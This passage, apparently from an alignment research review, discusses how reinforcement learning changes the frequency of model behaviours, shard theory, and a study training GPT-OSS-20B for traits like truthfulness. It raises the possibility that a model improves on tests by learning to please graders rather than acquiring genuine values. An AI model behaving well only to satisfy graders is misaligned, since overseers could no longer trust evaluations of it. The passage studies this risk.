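where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts and has an advantage of 1 therefore gains as much log-weight per batch as one that appears in 50% and has an advantage of 0.02. Using both quantities predicted the results more accurately than initial frequency alone, and the report compares predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs.

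This gives Turner's argument some support, because a behaviour that is already common can gain quickly from a small advantage. But the report also found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common a behaviour was. A value that starts out more common therefore has an advantage, but another value can still become more common if it leads to more reward.

These equations begin to supply the theory of shard strength that Turner wanted. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, makes the connection more explicit by proposing to describe language models in terms of computations that certain contexts activate and that gain or lose influence through selection. One of his examples is Turner's trash-collecting agent. However, the equations mostly track how often a behaviour appears. A model could be honest just as often while its reason changed from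 concern for users to fear of graders.

The same problem affects attempts to train good values directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B also did better in subject areas not covered by the training, and asking it to play a harmful character was less likely to make it behave badly. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

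GPT-OSS-20B's success looks like a value extending to new situations, though a model that had learned to please whoever was grading it might have improved on the same tests. Giving copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about what graders reward, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would help distinguish these explanations.

Varied training may not produce a general value. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers what happens when developers alternate between training objectives, as they often do with language models. The model might learn one approach that suits every objective, learn separate approaches for different contexts, or keep replacing one strategy with another. According to the essay, the outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the training environments apart and how much pressure it is under to use the same circuits for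 all of them. If it can easily tell them apart, adding more kinds of training might give it more context-bound values.
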